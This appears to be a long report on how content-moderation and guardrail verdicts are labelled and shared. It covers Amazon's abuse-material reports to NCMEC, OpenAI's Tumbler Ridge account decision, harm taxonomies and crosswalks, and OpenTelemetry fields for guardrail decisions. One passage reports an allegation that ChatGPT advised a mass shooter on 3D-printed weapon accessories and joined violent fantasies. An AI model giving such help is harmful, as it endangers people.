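Amazon had set its threshold low on purpose. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes a spokesperson who called the threshold "over-inclusive" and said it produced a high percentage of false positives. Such a threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because wrongly deleting a harmless picture matters very little. But Amazon also used the scan's verdict to decide what to report, and a false positive in a report takes up the time of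 people looking for abused children. NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026, after it had received all the reports.

A stricter threshold alone would not have made the reports useful, because they did not include the file, its hash (a digital fingerprint used for matching) or the address where Amazon had found it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), the police could not act on any of them. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user. Even the 4,376 correct reports were therefore of no use until Amazon later supplied web addresses where it could. The missing details probably also limited the harm from the false positives, since the reports did not identify anyone to investigate.

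Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include each file and its source address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). A report now means a confirmed match instead of a possible one, and the file and address give investigators something to act on.

### What "Generative AI" meant on the form

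The "Generative AI" box caused a separate problem. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking it means the file contains content believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for written requests for abuse images, known images that users uploaded as part of a prompt, and known images in training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* says NCMEC had known about this since at least February 2025, when Stanford researchers interviewed its staff.

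In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports, and none of Amazon's involved AI-generated images, so the headline was wrong about at least 78% of the total. The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg's story in January 2026. By then a press release for a Senate bill had cited the *Times* article as evidence that AI-generated abuse material was spreading at an alarming rate.

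NCMEC has since divided the 1.5 million AI-related reports it received in 2025 into categories, which it lists in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Other abuse material that companies said they found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
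| Users who tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt included | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | Over 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to tell what it was | Over 133,000 |

Only the third row clearly matches what most readers would understand by "AI-generated". NCMEC's annual report gives a larger figure of 182,000 reports about people who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material. That total appears to be the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows, so most of it depends on whether using AI on an abuse file without a text prompt counts as trying to generate something.

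Companies also failed to mark many AI-made images. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent files marked just over 11,000. Amazon's reports are probably missing from the second figure because they contained no files. Since some companies also ticked the box for real photographs, neither a ticked nor an unticked box reliably showed whether an image was AI-made.

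Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. NCMEC designed a form with one box for several different events, and Amazon could have explained its reports in the free-text field. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting system over several years, but that reports would only ever be as good as the information companies chose to provide. Separate boxes would have let Amazon say that it had found the images in training data. That would probably have prevented the misleading headlines, but the reports would still not have shown the police where the images came from.

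### Wrong labels and missing data

In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee released NCMEC's complaints about eight companies, which together sent 81% of the reports the CyberTipline received in 2025. Most of the complaints concern what a company chose to report or what it left out.

| Company | NCMEC's complaint | Likely type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation | Broader idea of what is reportable, or detection errors |
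| Discord | Routinely reported adult and gory content | The same |
| Meta | Did not fix false positives from a tool that looks for users who lie about their age | Detection errors |
| X.AI | Over 90% of reports at first had too little user information | Missing data |
| Grindr | Only 4% of reports had any location information, and even some "high-priority" ones had none | Missing data |

X.AI's case shows how to tell the two types apart, because its original reports to NCMEC lacked data that no new definition would have supplied. NCMEC took the problem to X Corp., which runs the social network X. After X Corp. stepped in, X.AI sent its past reports again with details such as the user's location, and NCMEC said that X.AI's reporting had improved.

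Discord's problem seems to have been closer to a problem of definition. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, its remedy was to make sure its reviewers reported only attachments that could be child sexual abuse material. Grindr's case may involve both types of problem, because besides adding location data, it promised to update its escalation flags so that staff use them appropriately.

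By August 2026, NCMEC said all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, credits his inquiry. NCMEC had already noticed better reports from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI early in the year, so the press coverage and NCMEC's own complaints may have helped too.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

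OpenAI's vice president of global policy described what happened to the account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should refer the account to the police. OpenAI decided that she had broken the rules and banned her. It did not refer the account because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was its threshold for a referral. In an earlier statement, quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*, OpenAI described the threshold as an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

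According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, the automated system had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 that its staff had considered a referral (*ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the police confirmed (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, Vancouver Sun, 2026). After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

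"Banned" meant that the user had broken OpenAI's rules on violence, not that OpenAI expected an attack. Elsewhere at the company, a ban can imply more. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company reports every instance of child sexual abuse material, including requests for it, to NCMEC, an outside body, and bans the account at once. A ban for violence usually comes without such a report, so someone who knew only the rule on abuse material might wrongly assume that the police had heard about every user banned for violence.

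There is no evidence that such a misunderstanding affected this case. OpenAI's reviewers could read the conversations and did not have to rely on a label. The dispute is about whether the company judged the conversations correctly, and who made the decision. The province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the review team had recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders had refused. No court has tested this allegation. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports it along with OpenAI's reply, in which the company called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said that it remained committed to working with governments and the police. If the province is right, the reviewers judged correctly that the police should be told, and the company's leaders overruled them.

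Outsiders cannot easily judge the decision because OpenAI refused to give the province the conversations. In November 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a media report on the conversations, which alleged that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and had taken part in graphic violent fantasies. If true, those allegations would also raise the question of why the chatbot answered, which is separate from whether OpenAI should have called the police.

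OpenAI has since changed its criteria. A conversation no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to refer it. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

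This is a case of semantic drift, since the same conversations would now lead to a different verdict. O'Leary wrote that some of the work on the criteria was done "several months" earlier, so OpenAI may have started applying looser criteria before the shooting. O'Leary's letter does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its threshold for calling the police could review the cases that narrowly missed the old threshold, because its records will otherwise still show them as "not referred".

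OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) now describes the steps separately. A flag sends a conversation to trained reviewers, who may dismiss it, find a violation or pass it on for more detailed investigation. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Its data request policy (OpenAI, 2026) sets a different standard for police requests, under which it discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

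The strongest objection to a low referral threshold is that most people who write about violence will never commit any. Police could end up visiting novelists and angry teenagers, and people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot. Amazon's million reports show how badly a low threshold can work when nobody checks the results. OpenAI's referrals should be more useful, because a person reviews each case and the company has the conversation and account details. Outsiders would need to know how many accounts OpenAI refers and what the police find to judge whether the new threshold is right, but neither the letter nor the later statement gives that information.

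### Malware labels

Security researchers have worked with conflicting verdicts for much longer. VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines and shows each engine's verdict. The engines' makers want to protect their own customers, while researchers who download the verdicts usually want a single reliable label for each file.

Researchers usually handle this with a threshold, counting a file as malicious if at least a certain number of engines flag it. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal, then recorded the daily verdicts of 65 engines on more than 14,000 files for a year. Individual engines changed their verdicts over time. Thresholds made the combined label more stable, but a badly chosen threshold still gave poor results. Engines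 that researchers had picked as trustworthy did not always perform well, and some groups of engines agreed so closely that they should not count as independent votes. Yang found a similar problem in tests of safety judges, described in the previous section.

Antivirus companies have found it harder to agree on names. In 1991 members of the Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO) proposed a standard way to name malware by its family and variant. Companies adopted parts of the scheme but never applied it uniformly, and they still use different names for the same family, such as Zeus and Zbot. Even with a shared format, companies that discover the same malware separately may choose different names.

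AVclass, a tool presented by Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues in 2016, works with the names that antivirus companies already use. It splits each engine's label into words, removes generic ones such as "trojan", and treats names that often appear on the same files as aliases. It then picks the most common family name for each file. On datasets with known families, its groupings reached an F1 score of up to 93.9%.

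The same method could help match the category names of different guardrails, but it would be less reliable for their verdicts. Two names for one malware family refer to the same code, which an analyst can inspect, whereas two guardrails' "hate" categories may cover different content. Often flagging the same messages would not make them aliases.

### Similar rules at eBay

The last case took place inside one company. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes an eBay system that writes documents for payment disputes, such as those where a buyer says a parcel never arrived. The documents must not reveal personal data and must follow the payment networks' rules.

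Before eBay unified its checks, separate services looked for personal data and prohibited content. Different teams wrote slightly different versions of "similar" rules, such as those defining a leak of personal data, and the rules grew further apart over time. If one team had treated a parcel's tracking number as personal data and another had not, "no personal data found" would have meant different things in their two services. A team that fixed a problem in one service also had to repeat the fix in the others.

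This is the closest of the four cases to the problem of mismatched guardrails, but it has the least evidence. Sundar and Morabia describe the problem in a few sentences and give neither a count of conflicting verdicts nor an example of a document that went wrong as a result. They report that eBay won 45.7% of disputes with the new system's summaries, compared with 34.6% in a control group. However, the groups were not randomised, and the new system also generated several drafts and picked the best, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistent rules.

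The new system puts the rules in one place, but its verdicts could be misread. It scores each draft on every check, takes a weighted average and accepts the draft if the average reaches a set threshold. With ten equally weighted checks and a threshold of 90%, it would accept a draft that failed the personal data check completely and passed the other nine. Someone who read "90% compliant" might assume that the draft had only minor faults. The system records its reasons for rejecting drafts. A team that wants to rule out leaks would need to make the personal data check a requirement, not just part of the average.

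None of these cases is a public incident report attributing an accident to mismatched guardrail labels, and it is unclear whether one exists. Companies have little reason to publish such a report. If a company's logs record only "flagged" or "passed", it may not be able to tell that the accident happened because the labels had different meanings.

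## Can guardrails share one list of harm categories?

Guardrails can share a list of category names, and several organisations have published lists for that purpose. Agreeing on what each category covers is harder. Two companies can both ban harassment but disagree about whether it includes trolling, and converting one list's labels to another's can turn "child abuse" into general "misconduct". Some developers have instead built guard models that apply whatever policy a company writes. This suits the company's own product, but anyone who hasn't read the policy learns little from a verdict of "violation".

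### Three general lists

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the list with the clearest boundaries. It has 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate and privacy. MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, created the list and uses it to grade chatbots. Meta based Llama Guard 3's categories on an MLCommons list.

Each definition describes both acceptable and unacceptable replies. A chatbot may describe violent crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. It may demean people for their profession, politics or criminal record, but not for sensitive personal characteristics. Further rules cover common edge cases. For example, a character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but the chatbot may not urge the user to. Companies can leave out two categories, sexual content and specialised advice, if these categories don't matter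 for a particular product.

Even guardrails with closely related lists can draw the boundaries of their categories differently. Under the MLCommons rules, a chatbot's reply that gives the correct polling hours without a disclaimer counts as unacceptable specialised advice, because annotators check for the disclaimer, not accuracy. Llama Guard 4's elections category covers false information, so it should pass the same reply.

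MLCommons also asks its annotators only whether a reply breaches any category, not which one. It then assumes that an unsafe reply belongs to the same category as the prompt. If a prompt meant to elicit defamation instead produces advice on fraud, the reply lowers the chatbot's grade for defamation. A poor grade in one category may therefore partly reflect a different harm.

The AIR 2024 taxonomy is much longer, with 314 categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) extracted them from a line-by-line reading of eight government policies and 16 company policies. The total depends partly on how the paper counts. It combines each type of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, which gives 72 categories, and does the same for discrimination and protected characteristics, which gives another 60.

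AIR 2024 can reveal differences between policy categories that share a name. The taxonomy divides harassment into 11 types, such as bullying, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Every company in the study prohibited harassment, but no company's policy covered more than six of these types. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark, takes its categories from AIR 2024. The taxonomy classifies the prohibitions in policies, not individual messages, so it has no rule for deciding when criticism becomes bullying.

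*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's list, which includes many risks that no guardrail could detect in a message, such as job losses and carbon emissions. IBM says many of its business customers use the list to think through the risks of their AI systems. The definitions are broad. "Spreading toxicity", for instance, covers hateful, abusive, profane and obscene content without distinguishing mild cases from serious ones.

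IBM also provides Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that link the Atlas to other lists, including AIR 2024, and to detectors such as IBM's Granite Guardian. Companies can add their own risks and links. Some of the links connect related but different risks. For example, the Atlas entry for hallucination, which means false output, lists "overreliance" from the security organisation OWASP as a related risk. Elsewhere, the Atlas defines over-reliance as a person trusting a model too much. Software that treated linked risks as equivalent would confuse a false answer with a person's trust in it.

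Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the audit firm Eticas, reduce this problem in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* by labelling each match as exact, close or narrow. They rate their category for leaks of personal information as an exact match for categories in AIR 2024 and IBM's Atlas, but only a narrow match for a clause on confidentiality attacks in the EU's AI Act.

Two auditors could use the same category name and still give the same system different grades, because the name doesn't set the severity scale. Eticas graded another team's published results on how often an early version of GPT-4 revealed an email address from earlier in its input, and rated a leak rate of 51% as severity 4 out of 5. The same rate would have been severity 5 if the model had leaked the address from its training data, because the person affected would not have known about the exposure. Eticas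 publishes these thresholds for one worked example and keeps most of the others private.

### Schemes for child sexual abuse images

Common labels are especially useful for child sexual abuse images, because companies, hotlines and police forces in different countries may handle the same file. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, uses four labels. Each combines a letter for the child's apparent stage of development (A for before puberty, B for during or after it) with a number for the content (1 for a sexual act, 2 for a sexualised display of the body). US companies can include these labels in their reports to NCMEC.

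INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, has developed a Universal Classification Schema. Analysts use it to describe what an image shows in common terms, and each country can then apply its own law. Two hotlines can therefore agree on what an image contains even if the image is illegal in only one of their countries.

Both schemes still require estimating age from a picture, which is hardest for older teenagers. The labels also don't carry over to chatbots. The MLCommons category "child sexual exploitation" covers text that describes or encourages the sexual abuse of anyone under 18, so a verdict in that category doesn't mean an image exists.

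### LionGuard 2's crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that maps one system's categories onto another's. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) needed one to compare their guardrail, which the Singapore government uses, with rivals such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint. LionGuard 2 has six categories: hateful, insults, sexual, violence, self-harm and misconduct. All except insults and violence have two severity levels.

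| Original category | LionGuard 2 category | Problem for someone reading the new label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "violence", "violence/graphic" and "harassment/threatening" | Violence | A threat against a colleague looks the same as a description of a battlefield injury |
| OpenAI: "self-harm" | Self-harm, level 1 or 2 | The original verdict doesn't show which level applies |
| Azure: "hate" | Hateful or insults | The original verdict doesn't show which category applies |
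| BeaverTails: "hate speech, offensive language" | Insults | Hate speech looks like a personal insult |
| Llama Guard 3: "privacy", "intellectual property", "specialised advice" and "elections" | None | The verdict disappears |

The last row matters most for safety. Tan and colleagues did not count verdicts outside their six categories. That is reasonable for comparing how well guardrails detect those six harms, but it would be dangerous in a product. If Llama Guard flagged a message only because it revealed someone's home address, software using this crosswalk would have no category for the verdict and might record the message as safe.

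Severity levels can also change what a verdict appears to mean. OpenAI has two narrower self-harm categories, intent and instructions. The crosswalk puts intent at level 1, "ideation", and instructions at level 2, which LionGuard 2's rules define as ongoing or imminent self-harm or a suicide attempt. A text explaining a method could therefore be labelled as ongoing or imminent self-harm, and a message from someone who intends to act tonight could be labelled as ideation.

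Verdicts about children are translated into different categories depending on which system produced them. OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors becomes "sexual", as does its category for adult content. Llama Guard's "child sexual exploitation" becomes both "sexual" and "misconduct", and BeaverTails' "child abuse" becomes only "misconduct". A team looking for child abuse in the translated results would have to search both categories, which also contain a lot of unrelated material.

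Local rules cause another mismatch. LionGuard 2's "hateful" category protects eight traits drawn from Singapore's constitution and its guidelines on fair employment, including race, religion and disability. Sexuality is not among them, so LionGuard 2's rules classify a slur about someone's sexuality as an insult. The crosswalk, however, translates every OpenAI "hate" verdict as "hateful". If OpenAI's endpoint labelled such a slur "hate", the translated verdict would contradict LionGuard 2's rules.

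### How accurate are the mappings?

Tan and colleagues' results indirectly test one mapping. For insults, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of only 3.0% on RabakBench, a Singaporean test set, and 0.6% on BeaverTails. The only Llama Guard category the crosswalk maps to insults is defamation, which concerns false claims that damage a person's reputation. Calling someone an idiot is an insult but makes no such claim. OpenAI's endpoint, whose "harassment" category is a much better match for insults, scored 50.5% and 39.2%, respectively. Llama Guard's scores are therefore mostly evidence of a bad mapping, and marking insults as "not covered" would have been more accurate.

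A second crosswalk shows that the mapping depends heavily on who makes it. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a safety dataset for training guardrails, maps the eight categories in OpenAI's moderation dataset onto its own list and gives six of them more than one possible match. "Violence", for example, can map to violence, criminal planning or illegal weapons. LionGuard 2 maps each of the eight to a single category. Aegis2.0 keeps sexual content involving minors separate, while LionGuard 2 merges it with explicit adult content.

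Some of these differences are unavoidable because the two lists have different categories to map onto. But the choice of mapping also affects scores, because Aegis2.0 uses its crosswalk to decide which categories count as correct. For violence, it accepts more categories than a one-to-one mapping would. Accepting more categories can raise a guardrail's measured accuracy without any change in its verdicts.

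Language models can also draw up crosswalks. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) uses language models to compare pairs of policy documents under 15 shared headings, and examines whether the results are stable across models and whether people agree with them. Because the paper tests comparisons of documents, even perfect agreement would not show that "harassment" is a good translation of "insults" for individual messages.

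A company can test a mapping on its own traffic. It could take 100 messages that OpenAI's endpoint labelled "harassment" and ask people to label them under LionGuard 2's rules. If people labelled 70 as insults, 20 as violence and 10 as neither, a mapping that translated "harassment" as insults would be right 70% of the time. If the company published this accuracy beside each row of the mapping, users could see which translations to rely on.

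### Letting each company write its own policy

The opposite approach is to abandon a common list. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) argues that the policies built into models and guardrails are typically vague, and that organisations using these systems cannot control those policies. Several newer guard models therefore take the policy as part of their input.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the best-known guardrails that take a custom policy, a company writes its rules in ordinary language and the model reasons about whether a text breaks them. Mozilla.ai's adapter, described in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, gives the model the policy as its standing instructions, and the reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for subtle subjects, for companies with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation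 matters more than speed.

The results so far are mixed. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger of these models was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal multi-policy test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. Applying several policies is harder than applying one, so these figures aren't comparable with scores from single-policy tests. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

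A guard model's accuracy can vary a lot between sets of policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a family of guard models that check the behaviour of AI agents against rules supplied by the user. The 4-billion-parameter version was 89.3% accurate on one test of custom policies and 71.8% accurate on another. A company would therefore need to test such a model on its own rules.

Verdicts from these models are also harder to share, because the recipient needs the policy behind each one to interpret it. In AdaGuard, a rule's identifier has no fixed meaning outside the policy supplied with it, so "rule 3" could concern payments at one company and personal data at another. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets users choose the categories and the threshold separately for each request, so two consecutive verdicts in one log could follow different policies.

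Training a private policy into the model creates a similar problem. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a guard model that follows a 14-category policy but doesn't receive the policy when it checks a conversation. An outside auditor could not tell from the model's input alone which rules it was applying.

### Roblox's test

Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, has 25 categories in its content policy. Some, such as directing users to other platforms and selling random items, have no equivalent in the MLCommons list. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents Roblox Guard 1.0, a model designed to adapt to new lists of categories. Roblox's policy experts labelled the 2,872 chatbot exchanges used to test it.

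| Guardrail | F1 on Roblox's test |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0, trained without synthetic data | 20.3% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% |

Of the 2,872 exchanges, 892 broke a rule, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 47%. Four of the six rivals scored below that, so they must have missed most violations. Several of them do well on public benchmarks, including WildGuard, which scored 84.4% on BeaverTails in the same study. Good results on general harms are therefore weak evidence that a guardrail will suit a platform with unusual rules.

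An experiment by Roblox Guard's researchers suggests that its score depended on task-specific tuning, although they say it did not. They created much of the training data by giving a language model Roblox's policy and asking for prompts that might lead a chatbot to break it. Other models then wrote replies and labelled the results. When the researchers left out this synthetic data, the score fell from 79.6% to 20.3%.

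Some of that fall may be unrelated to Roblox's policy. The synthetic data made up 45% of the training examples, and without it the model's score on OpenAI's moderation dataset also fell, from 70.3% to 49.2%. Even so, the experiment gives little support to the idea that a small guard model can apply an unfamiliar list from the definitions alone. GPT-4o's 66.3% is more encouraging, because Roblox had not trained it for the task.

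The test is also too small to assess every category. The paper describes it as having 23 categories, but one of these is "none". Eight of the others have eight examples or fewer, and intellectual property has only one.

### One list or many?

A common list makes guardrails easier to compare. If every maker reported results for the same categories, a buyer could see that one product covers privacy and another doesn't. A common list would also help with audits, since regulators cannot readily compare audits that use different lists, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out. It would also make it safer to pass verdicts between companies, because the receiving team could look up each verdict's category.

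A common list would also save work. Ten companies that each wanted to read the others' verdicts would need 45 crosswalks, one for each pair. If each company mapped its categories to the common list instead, they would need only ten. But each verdict would then go through two translations, and a detail lost in the first could not be recovered in the second.

Differences in law are a serious obstacle to a single list that everyone enforces. AIR 2024 found categories such as "subverting state authority" mainly in Chinese regulations and company policies, and it describes some of the resulting restrictions as censorship. A list without these categories would not meet the needs of a company operating in China. If the list included them, companies elsewhere that adopted it in full would block legitimate political speech.

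Cultural norms affect what counts as harmful, even where the law is not a factor. MLCommons wrote its standard in American English and in line with US norms, without a public comment period. It has since worked with Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, which consulted social workers, psychologists and journalists and wrote 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. This makes the test prompts more realistic for India, but it doesn't change what counts as a violation under the standard.

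The harms that matter also depend on the product. Nandwana and colleagues note that content about dating may be fine in a product for adults but not in one for children. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposed the categories that LionGuard 2 uses, gives the example of a company that makes aircraft parts. The company may not need to worry about hateful content, but a wrong technical answer could be dangerous. The paper advises organisations to start from existing lists and adapt them.

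Finally, lists become outdated. OpenAI dropped military uses and depictions of violence from its published usage policies in 2024. IBM's Atlas had four groups of risks in March 2025, and by October 2026 *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) listed a fifth, for AI agents. Eticas broadened "PII leakage" (leaks of personally identifiable information) and renamed it "sensitive information leakage". The old identifier now redirects to the new category, so counts from before and after the change aren't comparable.

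Most of these objections apply to a compulsory policy, not to a common reference list. A company can keep its own rules and still publish how each category relates to the MLCommons list, including where there is no match. Each verdict should keep its original label and the version of the list it was based on. Without them, the receiving company cannot correct a label that was translated wrongly.

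### Have shared names raised agreement?

It is unclear whether shared category names have made guardrails or people agree more often about individual messages. Proposals for common lists mostly argue that shared terms will help, and offer little evidence that verdicts became more consistent after anyone adopted such a list.

MLCommons's experience suggests that even detailed definitions leave room for disagreement. It had three people label each reply in its training data and used the majority's answer. After the first full version of the benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues still wanted clearer guidelines, more discussions with annotators and more ratings per reply. The annotators did not record which category a reply breached, so their labels cannot show whether they agreed about categories.

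The Bluesky study described earlier is more direct evidence about models, because adding detailed rules raised agreement between most pairs. The rules under a category name probably matter more than the name, although the study did not test names alone.

An experiment could separate the two effects by having several guard models label the same messages three times, once with their own categories, once with shared names only, and once with shared names and full definitions. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of filters that stop coding agents from leaking confidential data, uses part of this design. It tests four models on the same 927 prompts with an identical policy file. Adding a run with only the category names would show how much of any agreement depends on the definitions.

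## Can guardrails share one vocabulary for decisions?

A list of actions should be easier for guardrails to share than a harm taxonomy, because whether a product stopped a message doesn't depend on anyone's view of harm. Several developers have proposed such lists, but none has become a standard. The proposals differ in how they record a guardrail that only monitors, and the two with fixed lists have no value for a check that failed. Access-control software solved part of this problem years ago. Experience with a European law that makes platforms report moderation decisions on a common form suggests that companies will still fill in the same fields differently.

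### One field name, two meanings

Most of the proposals are for OpenTelemetry, the open standard for software monitoring data. Software that uses it records each operation, such as a call to a language model, in a span. The standard's semantic conventions set the names and meanings of the fields in each span, so one company's monitoring tools can read another's data.

A shared field name does not ensure that values are comparable, as *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) shows with input token counts. OpenAI's count includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's leaves them out. For a 10,000-token prompt with 9,000 tokens cached, OpenAI would report 10,000 and Anthropic 1,000. The OpenTelemetry convention asks for the total, so a developer who copied Anthropic's figure into the shared field would record only a tenth of the input.

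The developer can easily fix this error by adding the cached tokens, which Anthropic reports separately, but no similar calculation converts one guardrail's "high" into another's.

Software can partly check whether records follow a shared vocabulary. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes AI agents that write monitoring code and then use a tool called Weaver to compare the resulting records with the conventions. A comparison like this could catch a missing field or a decision that isn't on the list, but it could not establish that a message marked "deny" never reached the user.

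### A draft with five decisions

The fullest proposal, a draft, gives each guardrail check its own record in OpenTelemetry. The record contains one of five decisions (allow, deny, modify, warn or audit), with separate fields for the policy's version, the severity of the finding and a score. A reader could therefore see that a guardrail found something severe and still allowed it, which a single word like "flagged" would not show.

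One of the reviewers' three main objections was that the draft should use a scale of pass, review and fail instead of terms such as "allow" and "deny". The scale records a judgement, whereas those terms record an action, and the two can differ. For example, a message can fail a policy and still go through because the company is only testing the guardrail. A complete record therefore needs both the judgement and the action.

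Reviewers also asked for a field that shows whether the policy is enforced or only monitored. Without it, "deny" could mean that the product stopped the message or that it would have done so if the policy were enforced. The decision "audit" suggests that the guardrail recorded the content without intervening, but it doesn't show what the guardrail would have decided if it had been enforcing the policy.

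The third dispute was over whether to call the checking system a "guardian" or a "guardrail". This matters less, since either word could have the same definition. But if one company used "guardian" in its field names and another used "guardrail", a search for either word would miss the other company's records.

The draft does not seem to have reached the published conventions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. Wang's overview of the conventions includes model calls, agents' steps and evaluation results, but no guardrail decisions. On 4 December, Holloran found all the conventions still marked "Development", which means field names can change.

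A guardrail could report its finding in the existing field for evaluation results, which accepts a score, a label and an explanation, but this would not record what the product did next. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) argues that the conventions leave out verdicts by design, because companies' policies differ. That is a good reason not to standardise what counts as a violation, but a weaker reason not to standardise "stopped" and "let through". Kovrr sells governance products, so it has an interest in what the standard covers.

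### Microsoft's implementation

Microsoft has built a version of this design into its monitoring software for AI agents. The software attaches a record of each guardrail check to the operation the check protects, such as a model call or a tool call. The record includes the guardrail's name, what it checked and its decision. The documentation uses both "guardian" and "guardrail" for the checking system.

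The record lists each problem the guardrail detects as a separate finding. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires each finding to have a category and a severity. The score, the policy's version and a decision for that finding are optional.

These requirements could produce misleading records. WildGuard reports harm without a severity, so a developer who used it would have to invent one. The score is a "risk/confidence score" from 0 to 1, but risk and confidence are different quantities, as the comparison of OpenAI's scores with Azure's levels showed. Because the policy's version is optional, a log may not show that the meaning of "deny" changed after an update.

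Microsoft's example code for Python has a more serious problem. It opens the record with the decision "allow", runs the check, and changes the decision to "deny" if the guardrail finds hate speech. If the check crashed before the change, the record could still say "allow". Microsoft's JavaScript version has a separate way to record errors, so a careful reader could still find the failure, but a dashboard that counted only decisions would count it as an approval. Starting the record with "not yet decided" would be safer.

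An operation may also have several guardrail records, one for each check. If one contains "allow" and another contains "deny", the reader needs to know the product's rule for combining them to tell whether the message got through.

Microsoft stores findings under a name that begins with "microsoft" instead of a shared OpenTelemetry name, so other companies' tools would need to be configured to look there. Other products also have their own vocabularies. ai-tool-guard, which checks agents' tool calls, uses "allow", "deny" and "require-approval". NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has a field that becomes true when a guardrail stops the request.

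### Two rival drafts

In the rival draft *Proposal*, the GitHub user slovingu8688-beep began by pointing out a problem in audits. OpenTelemetry records what an AI system did, but has no standard way to prove that the system considered an action and deliberately didn't take it. If an agent never sent a payment, its log would look the same whether a guardrail had stopped the payment or the agent had never attempted it.

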